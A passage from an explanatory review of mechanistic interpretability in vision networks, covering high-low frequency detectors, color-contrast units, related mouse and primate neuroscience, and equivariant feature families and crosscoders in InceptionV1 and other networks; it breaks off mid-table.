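The researchers say the columns of weights resemble those of the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector whose columns follow the pattern 1, 2, 1. In a simplified version of the circuit, each cell of a 3×3 grid has the value 1 if it contains fine texture, −1 if it contains coarse texture and 0 if the boundary runs through it. The detector averages the left and right columns separately, with the weights 1, 2 and 1, and subtracts the right average from the left.

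| Texture in the patch | Left average | Right average | Difference | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine upper left, coarse lower right | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fine top, coarse bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The detector does not respond to any uniform texture, and it responds less as the boundary turns away from its preferred angle. It is in effect an edge detector for texture instead of brightness. Rotating the grid of weights produces the rest of the family. Olah and colleagues had already used this circuit in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (December 2020) to illustrate what is probably the simplest way for a network to build rotated features.

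### Limits of the two-factor account

Reducing the weights to two factors simplifies them, and the article gives no figure for how much is left out. The calculation also ignores the ReLUs between the layers. The researchers concede that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but they think it reasonably indicates how the detectors would respond if the intermediate neurons were active.

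InceptionV1's design might also make the factors look cleaner than they are. These detectors are in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, where a bottleneck combines the conv2d2 neurons into fewer channels before the 3×3 filters arrange them in space. The researchers point out that NMF has much the same structure. This is probably a minor problem, because the bottleneck has 96 channels in the network's published design, far more than the two factors, and the researchers found similar factors in networks without a bottleneck.

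Neuron 181 of conv2d2 doesn't fit the scheme neatly. It appears to respond to a contrast between textures, so it already has a direction. Yet its weights to unit 70 of mixed3a resemble those of an ordinary member of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. If a high-low frequency detector used neuron 181's direction, the weights should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary would be. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies. If so, unit 70 uses it as a texture detector despite its direction.

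The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which might explain why the feature visualizations have only these colors on their high-frequency side. Someone relying on the visualizations could think the colors are essential to what the neurons detect, when they may be a minor side effect of the inputs.

### What later neurons do with the signal

The researchers ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the Euclidean norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, to find which depend most on the family. Eight of the top twenty take part in some form of boundary detection. The others include detectors for bumps, lines, curves and textures. The article calls boundary detection by far the family's main use. Eight in twenty is suggestive, but would be more informative alongside the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer.

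The weights of individual neurons are more convincing evidence. Neuron 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights along a vertical line from both the detectors for fine texture on the left and those for fine texture on the right. Edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines also excite it. Three other object boundary detectors also give similar weights to high-low frequency detectors that differ only in which side is fine. This makes sense for finding outlines, since the object in focus can be on either side.

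Negative weights are also useful. A change of frequency excites neuron 314, a double boundary detector, at some angles and inhibits it at others. The researchers interpret the inhibition as a check that the object continues in a particular direction, since a boundary there would be evidence that it doesn't.

All this evidence comes from reading weights. The researchers could have tested whether the boundary detectors rely on the fifteen neurons by silencing those neurons and measuring how much worse the detectors performed on photographs with blurred backgrounds. Other cues, such as edges and color, might make up for much of the loss.

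### Counterparts in other networks

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They compared single neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate those in InceptionV1. According to the article, each network has its own family that covers all directions, though the exact orientations vary. "Zoom In" also shows examples from VGG19.

| Network | Layer | Relative depth |
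|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The agreement is striking but partly luck, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, and neighboring layers are more than ten percentage points apart. Equal percentages can also correspond to very different numbers of layers, since 29% is the second layer in AlexNet but about the fourteenth in a 50-layer network.

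The similar weights are better evidence that the networks have the same feature. NMF produced a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again arranged in nearly opposite ways. The researchers asked for two factors, so the number is not evidence, but the method did not require one factor to prefer fine textures and the other coarse ones. This evidence goes further than the early comparison of curve detectors, which showed similar neurons in several networks but not that similar weights produce them.

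The training data seem to matter less than one might expect. In a copy of AlexNet trained to recognize places, the researchers found candidates, which they call approximate, for three directions: fine to coarse going up, going down, and from one side to the other. Most photographs of places and objects contain some blur and smooth surfaces, so the result doesn't show what would happen with very different images. The researchers suspect that one could construct artificial training images that wouldn't produce these detectors.

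### No re-test with newer methods

Nobody appears to have re-examined high-low frequency detectors with the methods that revised the account of curve detectors. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the branch of mixed3a that contains these neurons, but reported no results about them. Gorton did split a boundary neuron that uses the high-low frequency signal, number 376 in mixed3b, into a general and a fur-specific detector. Bozoukov started at mixed4a, a later layer. Fel and colleagues returned to InceptionV1 in 2026, but they studied the orientation of curves.

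The fifteen neurons could therefore be separate features or samples of one continuous feature, and the same question is open for curves. The two factors make a continuous feature plausible, because the network could detect a boundary at any angle by rotating the same arrangement of weights. But the shared inputs aren't conclusive, because fifteen separate detectors could use them too.

### Two-part neurons in the mouse brain

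Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that discovering a feature in an artificial network and later finding it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for this. A possible match came from a study of the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and was published in *Nature Neuroscience* as Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

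The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons at a time. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. For 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predictions and recordings was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings. The model let them search for images that strongly activate a neuron much faster than they could in a living animal.

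For each neuron, they first found the image with the highest predicted response, and then 20 more that excited the neuron strongly but looked as different from one another as possible. They did this by minimizing

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min d(I_i, I_j)

where r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the response to the best image, and d is the distance between two images, measured pixel by pixel. The first part penalizes any image that falls below 85% of the best response. The second rewards a larger distance between the two most similar images, with λ setting how much this counts. The procedure is close to feature visualization with a diversity term.

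When the researchers showed the images to the same mice, the varied images produced, on average across 500 neurons, 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the 85% the model predicted. Many of the neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded to a particular pattern in a fixed position, and the other responded to a texture even when the researchers shifted it. Images that matched this description produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images with a movable texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%.

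The two parts also differed in spatial frequency. About 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons preferred higher frequencies in the part with the movable texture, and about 5% preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues then took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. According to the model, 99% of the neurons preferred images with a boundary. The stripes in the best image differed across the boundary in frequency alone for 39% of neurons, in orientation alone for 22%, and in both for 38%.

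In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's leaders, contrasts these neurons with classic V1 cells, which respond to edges in brightness. The most important similarity between the study's neurons and those in InceptionV1 is that both can respond to a change in texture that a simple edge detector would miss.

### How close the match is

The mouse neurons are less symmetrical than those in InceptionV1. On the low-frequency side they need a specific pattern in a specific place, whereas the artificial detectors use general texture factors on both sides. The preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a control experiment in which allowing a movable texture in both parts reduced the predicted response to 69% of its level with one fixed part. A typical mouse neuron therefore resembles a texture detector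 joined to a simple pattern detector.

The preference for different frequencies appeared in about three quarters of the mouse neurons, whereas high-low frequency detectors make up only 15 of the 256 neurons (6%) in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer. In the mouse it looks more like a general tendency than a specialized family, and its effect on individual responses can be small. When the researchers varied the natural texture in one part of the receptive field, the median correlation between its frequency and the predicted response was only 0.09 for the movable part and −0.14 for the fixed part, equivalent to about 1% and 2% of the variation in the response.

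Another concern is that some of the resemblance to InceptionV1 could come from the model of the mouse neurons, which is itself a convolutional network. Recordings from living mice largely rule this out for the two-part structure. But the researchers ran the tests with striped birds only in the model, and those tests provide much of the evidence about frequency boundaries. As a partial safeguard, they put simulated versions of the classic V1 cells through the same test, and most preferred stripes without a boundary.

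The mouse study was not designed to look for high-low frequency detectors, which makes it less likely that the researchers found them because they expected to. But at least one of them knew of the earlier work. "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's authors, for discussing the earlier work's connections with neuroscience.

The 2025 preprint's abstract suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The journal version's abstract drops this claim, and its discussion says only that both may share the two-part structure with its frequency bias. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the study supports the idea that brains and artificial networks both use changes in spatial frequency to find boundaries but doesn't establish that they use the same feature.

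Ding and colleagues also leave open whether the mouse brain uses the same circuit. They examined 706 connected pairs of neurons and found that the receiving neuron generally tolerated more variation in its preferred image than the sending neuron did, which is consistent with building complex detectors from simpler ones. To match the circuit in InceptionV1, the inputs would have to fall into a high-frequency and a low-frequency group, with opposite effects on the two sides of the receptive field. The analysis covered only excitatory neurons, so it could not have revealed the inhibitory half of such a circuit.

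## Color-contrast units

Color-contrast units respond when one hue lies on one side of the receptive field and a nearly opposite hue lies on the other. They compare color across a boundary, as high-low frequency detectors compare texture. Hue is a color's position on the color wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Opposite hues, such as green and magenta, are 180 degrees apart. About 26 of the 64 neurons in InceptionV1's first layer are color-contrast units, and each of the next four layers contains more of them or close relatives. The Circuits thread has no article devoted to them, so the evidence for this family is thinner and more scattered than for curve detectors.

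### One hue against its opposite

A neuron in conv2d0 reads red, green and blue values directly from the pixels, so its weights fully describe what it does. In an idealized color-contrast unit, the weight for color channel c at position (x, y) is

w(x, y, c) = s(x, y) · v_c

where s is positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other, and v sets which colors count as positive. For green against magenta, v could be (−½, 1, −½) for red, green and blue. Pure green (0, 1, 0) then scores 1, and magenta (1, 0, 1) scores −1. Every shade of gray scores 0, because the three numbers in v add up to zero. The unit subtracts the right side's score from the left side's.

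| Left side | Right side | Left score | Right score | Difference | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Magenta | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Magenta | Green | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Yellow | Blue | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | Green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal unit does not respond to a uniform color or to an edge whose two sides differ only in brightness. It responds at half strength to yellow against blue, so its tuning to green and magenta is broad.

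Two angles describe such a unit: the hue on its left side before any rotation, and the amount of rotation. The unit in the table has hue 120 and orientation 0. Adding 180 degrees to the hue puts magenta on the left and green on the right. Turning the original unit upside down does exactly the same, because the green side moves to the right. Olah and colleagues write this as

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

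The formula for the weights shows why. Moving halfway around the color wheel changes v to −v, and rotating the unit half a turn changes s to −s. Either change gives the same result, because s · (−v) equals (−s) · v, and making both restores the original unit. A chart with 12 hues and 8 orientations would therefore have 96 cells but only 48 different units, each appearing twice. Olah and colleagues avoid this by showing all 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue. The bottom of their chart continues at the top, shifted by half a turn.

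Shifting both of a unit's preferred hues by 180 degrees is the same as turning the unit upside down only if the two hues are exact opposites. Suppose a unit prefers hue 120 on the left and hue 280 on the right, which are 160 degrees apart. Shifting both hues gives 300 on the left and 100 on the right, while turning the unit upside down gives 280 and 120. The results differ by 20 degrees on each side, so the rule is only approximate for real units.

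### Circuits for spots and lines

Color center-surround units respond to one hue in the middle and the opposing hue around it. In the catalogue they first appear in conv2d2, and Olah and colleagues found them as late as the network's seventh or eighth layer. The circuit that builds them combines color-contrast units of several orientations. A simplified version has positions to the left and right of the center, above it and below it. A contrast unit adds 1 if its green side faces the center and subtracts 1 if its green side faces outward.

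| Image | Green faces inward | Green faces outward | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green spot on magenta | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Magenta spot on green | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Straight boundary at the right position, green on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight boundary at the left position, green on the left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Green everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the signs of the weights turns a detector for a green spot on magenta into one for a magenta spot on green, and the network builds both from the same contrast units. The contrast units depend on orientation, but the spot detectors do not. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights follow the pattern of the high-low frequency circuit with inputs and outputs exchanged, since that circuit builds detectors with a direction from inputs without one.

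Center-surround units also connect to center-surround units in the next layer. The earlier unit for the same hue excites each later unit, and earlier units for slightly different hues tend to inhibit it, which should narrow the range of hues it responds to. In the earliest layers, the inhibition comes from very different hues instead. The researchers chose these examples for their simple weights. They mention that other units respond to a whole range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections.

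Line detectors use color differently. A color change across a line is evidence that the line is a real boundary, while a color change along it is evidence against. Olah and colleagues found matching weights. A horizontal line detector is excited by color-contrast units with different hues above and below, and inhibited by those with different hues to the left and right. Leaving out its other inputs, its total is roughly

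z = Σ_h [across(h) − along(h)]

where the sum runs over the hues h. Since every hue contributes in the same way, the line detector responds to a red berry against a green leaf of equal brightness much as it would to a blue flower against yellow grass. It keeps the direction of the boundary and discards the colors.

### Detecting the absence of color

Until mixed3a, color-contrast units look for a change from one hue to a nearly opposite one. In mixed3a, neurons appear that compare color with no color at all. They depend on black-and-white detectors, which have an unusually simple circuit: almost all of their large weights are negative and come from color detectors. The Circuits researchers summarize the computation as NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR ...). In numbers, this is approximately

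max(0, b − Σ w_i · c_i)

where c_i is the response of color detector i, w_i is the strength of its inhibition, and b is a positive constant. With b and every w_i equal to 1, the output is 1 if no color is present, 0.7 if one color detector responds at 0.3, and 0 if any of them responds at full strength. Some positive constant is necessary, because a neuron whose inputs can only lower its value would otherwise never fire. Read literally, the formula would also make the detector fire on a blank gray wall as strongly as on a black-and-white photograph.

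Nine neurons, all in one branch of mixed3a, detect boundaries between colored and colorless regions. They combine a general color signal on one side with a black-and-white signal on the other. Later neurons combine these detectors into units for a colorless center surrounded by color, or the reverse. The researchers suggest that black-and-white detectors may also help recognize grayscale photographs, which could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. They found one neuron that responds to black-and-white portraits.

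### How much the researchers tested

In conv2d0, a neuron's weights are enough to show that it compares two hues. For later layers, the evidence consists of feature visualizations and of circuits that the researchers selected as clear examples. The two articles that describe the color-contrast family report no tuning curves for hue and no experiments with drawn color boundaries. The hand-written curve circuit worked only in grayscale. Dey and colleagues found the expected color contrasts in the activations of the first two layers, which is independent evidence for the family, but they judged by eye.

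A controlled test would be easy to run. Someone could draw a boundary between two opposite hues of equal brightness and vary the hue h and the orientation θ separately. An ideal unit that prefers h₀ and θ₀ would have a value before the ReLU proportional to

cos(h − h₀) · cos(θ − θ₀)

This has two equal peaks, one at the preferred combination and the other with both angles shifted by 180 degrees. The test would measure how closely real units match the symmetry and which combinations of hue and orientation are missing. It could also be a first step towards finding out whether the units are separate features or samples of one continuous surface, which is also unresolved for curves.

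Using a sparse autoencoder, Gorton also found color contrast in a neuron outside the family, the unclassified neuron 44 of conv2d1, where it is mixed with complex Gabor filters and brightness gradients of several orientations. One of the autoencoder's features, number 196, responds fairly cleanly to a brightness gradient, and neuron 44 is the neuron most involved in it. Gorton doesn't estimate how common such mixtures are, but if they are common, counting neurons underestimates how many color contrasts the network represents.

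However, a neuron can respond to both brightness gradients and color contrasts without having two separate functions. If the color weights in the idealized unit were (−¼, 1, −¼), they would add up to ½ instead of zero. The filter would then score 1.5 on a green-magenta boundary and 0.5 on a white-black one. An SAE could split this filter into two features if photographs usually contained one kind of boundary without the other. This can't fully explain neuron 44, since one filter has one orientation and the neuron's brightness features have several.

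### A messy first layer

Olah and colleagues guess that a weak training signal left InceptionV1's first-layer filters messy, and a comparison in their article on equivariance fits this. To show a first layer full of rotated, rescaled and recolored copies, they used weights from the TF-Slim version of InceptionV1, a reimplementation for the TensorFlow library, because its filters are cleaner. That version includes batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values to a standard average and spread across a batch of training images. The researchers think this gave the filters a cleaner training signal.

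The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because two separately trained networks also start from different random weights and may differ in other training settings. A fair test would be to train the same design several times with and without batch normalization, and measure how closely each filter matches the ideal formulas.

If the guess is right, the ten or so conv2d0 neurons that fit neither main family might be poorly trained filters rather than unfamiliar features. Poor training could also explain the mixture in neuron 44, since that neuron only adds up the outputs of conv2d0. The evidence for the two main families is stronger, because other networks show them more clearly than InceptionV1 does. A catalogue drawn from one trained network can therefore identify families to look for in other networks, but it can't show which of their irregularities matter.

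The amount of color in the catalogue could also depend on the training images. Many training methods randomly change the colors of images so that a network learns not to depend on them. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) refers in its title to the "color-crippling effects" of this practice on networks trained without labels. To compare such networks, it uses a color selectivity index,

α = 1 − (total response to grayscale images) / (total response to the same images in color)

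For example, a neuron whose total response falls from 100 to 70 has an index of 0.3. Neurons with an index above 0.25 count as highly color selective, and those below 0.1 as practically color-blind. *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) addresses the problem in much newer models, including vision transformers such as DINOv2.

### Color selectivity in other networks

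Other groups had measured color selectivity before the Circuits thread began. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) measured it in VGG-M, an ImageNet-trained network with five convolutional layers. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that excite it most and found the direction in which the colors of this average vary most. Their index is the angle between this direction and the brightness axis, divided by 90 degrees. It is 0 if the average varies only between light and dark, and 1 if it varies only in color.

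By this measure, 40% of the neurons in the first layer were color selective, 30% in the second, and about 20% in the deeper layers. In InceptionV1's first layer, 26 neurons, or 41%, are color-contrast neurons. The figures are close partly by luck, because the methods differ. The index also gives high scores to neurons that respond to a single color, such as a neuron for red mushrooms in VGG-M's fourth layer. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* adds that the method assumes a neuron's color preferences match the colors in its averaged image.

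Rafegas and colleagues also showed that VGG-M depends heavily on color. It misclassified 27.5% of the test photographs in color and 51.1% in grayscale. Some of the increase may come from the unfamiliarity of grayscale images rather than the loss of useful information.

None of these measurements shows that a neuron compares two colors. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, make this objection to a 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell, which found neurons that respond to pairs of roughly opposite hues. Such a neuron might compare the two hues, or it might respond to either one without distinguishing them. Showing a comparison requires finding one color that excites the neuron and another that inhibits it, a pattern neuroscientists call color opponency.

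Harris and colleagues automated the test and applied it to 2,490 small networks, most of them trained on photographs 32 pixels wide. They called a neuron color-opponent if it responded more strongly to some hues than to a black image, and less strongly to others. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using black-and-white stripes, and called neurons that passed both tests double-opponent. Most color-opponent neurons were also spatially opponent. When the second layer had only a few channels, almost all of its neurons were double-opponent. The researchers then changed the networks or their images to find out where the opponency comes from.

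| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights, no training | No opponent neurons |
| Red, green and blue channels shuffled at random | Most color opponency disappears, spatial opponency remains |
| All hues rotated by 90 degrees | Preferred hues shift by roughly 90 degrees |
| Photographs of house numbers | Little color opponency |
| ImageNet photographs, 128 pixels wide | Fewer opponent neurons than with the small photographs |

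The shuffled images still contain color boundaries, but a given object no longer has a consistent color. Networks therefore seem to learn color opponency because particular objects tend to have particular colors. This could explain the Circuits family of color-contrast units, though the thread never tested it. The ImageNet result is the most relevant to InceptionV1 but also the least reliable, because those networks classified only 5% to 20% of images correctly.

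The main opponent pair in the trained networks was green and magenta, which resembles the green-purple units in InceptionV1. This pairing comes partly from how computers store images. Even before training, neurons responded most strongly to hues whose red, green and blue values are each at their maximum or minimum, as they are in green and magenta.

The test would also miss an ideal color-contrast unit, which responds to neither a uniform color nor a gray pattern. Harris and colleagues varied the hue of the whole stimulus and used only gray stripes, so they would classify such a unit as unresponsive on both counts. The units they detected must be somewhat unbalanced, so their double-opponent neurons overlap with the Circuits family but are not the same category.

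### Opponent cells in primates

In primates, color opponency appears before the signal reaches the cortex. Some cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, are excited by red light and inhibited by green, while others oppose blue and yellow. Later recordings showed that the exact color axes follow the responses of the eye's cone cells. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) found that the color units in AlexNet's first layer were similar, with broad tuning to two directions in color space.

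Double-opponent cells in the primary visual cortex match the Circuits family more closely. Like the ideal unit, they respond strongly to color patterns and weakly or not at all to a uniform color. Harris and colleagues report that most color-opponent cells in this area of the macaque brain are also selective for orientation. The center-surround units have a counterpart too. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Conway and Livingstone recorded macaque cells with roughly circular red-green and yellow-blue receptive fields.

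The similarity is weaker in deeper layers. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) found that preferred hues in AlexNet and two VGG networks became concentrated around blue and orange with depth, unlike in biological vision. In *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, Flachot (2022) lists this "inverse progression of hue tuning" as a limitation, but judges that the similarities outweigh the differences.

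The order in which the features appear also differs. In the primate visual system, center-surround cells come first and most orientation-selective cells appear later, in the cortex, whereas InceptionV1 starts with oriented color-contrast units and builds center-surround units from them. One possible reason is that the optic nerve has limited capacity. Harris and colleagues built on earlier work that found center-surround units form early in a network if its second layer is a narrow bottleneck. InceptionV1 has no such bottleneck, since its second layer has 64 channels, as many as its first.

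## Families of rotated, mirrored and recolored features

Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and color-contrast units all come in sets of near-copies that differ in angle, hue or both. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of features in early vision seem to vary by rotation, hue, scale or some combination. If they are right, someone who understands one member of a family largely understands the rest. InceptionV1's design provides copies of each feature at different positions, but the network learned the rotated and recolored copies during training.

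### The definition, and where it fails

The technical name for the pattern is equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a group G of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in G and every input x. In words, transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. The two transformations need not look alike, since g can rotate an image on the left side and reorder a list of numbers on the right. A group is a set of transformations in which any two combine to give another member and each can be undone. If the output doesn't change at all, f is invariant, which is a special case.

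A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts by design. If the image shifts, the grid of activations shifts with it, except for the effects of the image's edges and pooling.

For curves, Olah and colleagues define f(x) as the list of the ten curve detectors' activations at one position. The group consists of the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Rotating the image by 36 degrees around that position moves every activation one place along the list, and the last one moves to the front. The table uses invented activations for ten evenly spaced detectors and a curve at 72 degrees.

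| | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for the original image, f(x) | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same numbers moved one place, g·f(x) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Activations for the turned image, f(g·x) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The last two rows match, so the definition holds. The real neurons satisfy it only approximately, because they are unevenly spaced. If the fourth detector preferred 118 degrees instead of 108, it might respond to the turned image with 80 instead of 100. The definition also covers only whole steps, since no reordering of ten numbers corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees.

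Some families depart further from the definition. A family may be missing one of the expected copies. In other cases, the transformations don't form a group or don't correspond to any simple operation on an image. For example, the network has short-snout and long-snout versions of some dog-head features. Lengthening the snout turns the first version into the second, but there is no third version for a still longer snout, and no standard image operation lengthens a snout. Olah and colleagues still call these cases equivariance because the weights follow the same pattern. This loose usage makes the claim that equivariance is widespread harder to test, because almost any two related features could count as transformed versions of each other.

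### Kinds of copies

| What varies | Examples | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | edges, lines, curves, high-low frequency detectors | early layers |
| Scale | circle detectors | small versions in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | color center-surround units | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | color-contrast units | early layers |
| Reflection | dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a human beside an animal | middle layers |
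| Looser properties | snout length, human or dog, camera perspective | features for heads, animals and scenes |

Detectors for hatched textures repeat after a 90-degree rotation, while line detectors repeat after 180 degrees. The camera perspective example comes from a network trained to recognize places, not from InceptionV1.

The change from rotated copies to mirrored pairs in the middle layers makes sense given what the features detect. A curve can appear at any angle in a photograph, but dogs are usually upright and face left or right, so a detector for an upside-down dog would rarely be useful.

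### Three types of circuit

The weights between features follow a matching pattern. Olah and colleagues sort the circuits by whether the inputs and outputs vary with the transformation.

In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, the input features respond the same way regardless of the transformation, and the output features come in transformed copies. Examples include the circuit for high-low frequency detectors and one that produces a mirrored pair of units that respond to a human beside an animal. In one unit of that pair, the weights from human detectors are positive on the left and negative on the right, while the weights from other detectors, mainly for dogs, are the opposite. The other unit has both sets of weights reversed.

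An equivariant-to-invariant circuit can combine rotated versions of a feature into one that responds the same way at any rotation. For example, early line-like detectors of many orientations feed into a very small circle detector. At each point on a circle, the edge is at right angles to the line from the center. The same line-like detectors also feed into a detector for diverging lines, whose edges run outward from the center like spokes.

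| Position relative to the center | Orientation that excites the circle detector | Orientation that excites the diverging-lines detector |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below | horizontal | vertical |
| Left or right | vertical | horizontal |

If the image turns by 90 degrees, a horizontal edge above the center becomes a vertical edge beside it. Because the edge's position and orientation turn together, it still matches the circle detector's weights, and the output stays the same. A similar pattern recurs at larger scales, where small curves form small circles in one layer and large curves form large circles in a later one.

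In one mirrored example, separate units detect dog heads facing left and right, and a later unit combines them to detect heads facing either way. The later unit's weights for the two inputs are mirror images of each other.

In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, both inputs and outputs come in copies, and the weight depends on the relation between them. If W(a → b) is the weight from feature a to feature b, and T transforms both, then

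W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Suppose each of two layers has ten curve detectors at evenly spaced orientations. There are 100 connections between them, but only ten possible differences in angle, so ten grids of weights and their rotated copies describe all 100. The curve circuit approximates this pattern, and its detectors excite those of the same orientation in the later layer and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. The researchers illustrate the pattern with four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their clean weights and even spacing.

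A circuit's type depends on the transformation considered. The circuit from color-contrast units to line detectors is equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation but equivariant-to-invariant for hue, because the line detectors discard the colors.

### Forcing a network to have rotated copies

Engineers can impose the equation for W when they design a network. Convolution imposes it for shifts. A fully connected network trained on images learns similar Gabor filters at many different positions, whereas a convolutional network needs only one copy of each. Group convolutions, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, extend this to rotations and other groups of transformations.

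Olah and colleagues tested their account by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If they had identified real families in InceptionV1, the new network should learn similar ones. In mixed3b they found counterparts of the families of curve, boundary, oriented fur and divot detectors. Divot detectors respond to a sharp curve that sticks out.

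The researchers present this as a successful prediction and a check against fooling themselves, but it is a modest one. The design guaranteed rotated families, so the experiment tested only what those families would detect, and the researchers judged the resemblance by eye. They describe the network's accuracy as "abysmal", which they attribute to making no effort to tune it. The result shows that detecting curves and boundaries is useful even to a network trained under quite different constraints, but not how closely the families in the original network approach exact symmetry.

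### Group crosscoders

Researchers identified the 2020 families by looking at neurons one by one. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) tried to find such families automatically in mixed3b. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several sets of activations with one shared set of features. Gorton's sets are the activations for 32 versions of the same image: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and the mirror image of each. Gorton tracks the same point in the scene as the image rotates and takes each set of activations there.

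The crosscoder receives only the activations x₀ for the untransformed image and must predict the activations x for all 32 versions. It computes

strengths: s = ReLU(W x₀ + b)

prediction: x̂ = D s + d

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ s_i ‖D_i‖

where D_i is the dictionary vector of feature i. With the 480 neurons of mixed3b, the crosscoder predicts 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers from 480. Each dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, and each block gives the feature's effect on the layer after one of the transformations.

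Rotating a feature now only requires moving its blocks around. For a simplified case with four rotations, let U, L, D and R stand for the layer's activations for curves that face up, left, down and right. A feature for upward curves has the blocks (U, L, D, R), because the curve faces left after one turn, down after two and right after three. A feature for leftward curves has the blocks (L, D, R, U). Compared block by block, the two have nothing in common, but moving the last block of the second to the front makes them identical. Gorton measures similarity at the best such alignment,

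S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g(f_j))

where f_i and f_j are dictionary vectors and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.

Comparing the blocks within one feature shows its rotational symmetry. Rotating a vertical line in 90-degree steps makes it horizontal, then vertical again, so its blocks are (V, H, V, H) and the first matches the third. In the trained crosscoder, the blocks of feature 295, a line detector, match after 180 degrees, while those of curve detectors match only after 360. These measurements confirm a distinction that researchers had made by eye in the catalogue.

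Gorton looked for families by plotting the features with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar items close together on a flat map of high-dimensional data. The map shows clusters that largely match the families described in 2020. Within the cluster of divots and corners, the features range from angular to rounded. A similar map of an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features shows some structure within families, such as among the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families are less obvious.

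Gorton judged the clusters by eye rather than with a numerical score, such as the share of features whose nearest neighbor has the same label in the original catalogue. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is also uneven. The ordinary autoencoder's map used plain cosine similarity, which separates two curve features that differ only in orientation, so some of the clearer grouping in the other map must come from aligning the features before comparing them. An appendix describes an earlier approach that records how each ordinary feature responds to every transformed image, which would allow the same alignment, but it gives no results for this approach.

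### Separating the feature from its orientation

An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to need a separate feature for each orientation of the same thing. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, train one to give the same feature strengths for every orientation of an image. A separate matrix M describes the effect of a rotation g on the activations ψ,

ψ(g·x) ≈ M ψ(x)

For ten evenly spaced curve detectors and a 36-degree rotation, the matrix M would move each activation to the next detector. M can be any matrix, so it can also describe rotations that mix neurons in more complicated ways.

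The researchers measured how much of the activations' variance M could predict after 90-degree rotations, and compared this with the result of assuming that the activations don't change.

| Network and images | Assuming no change | With the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
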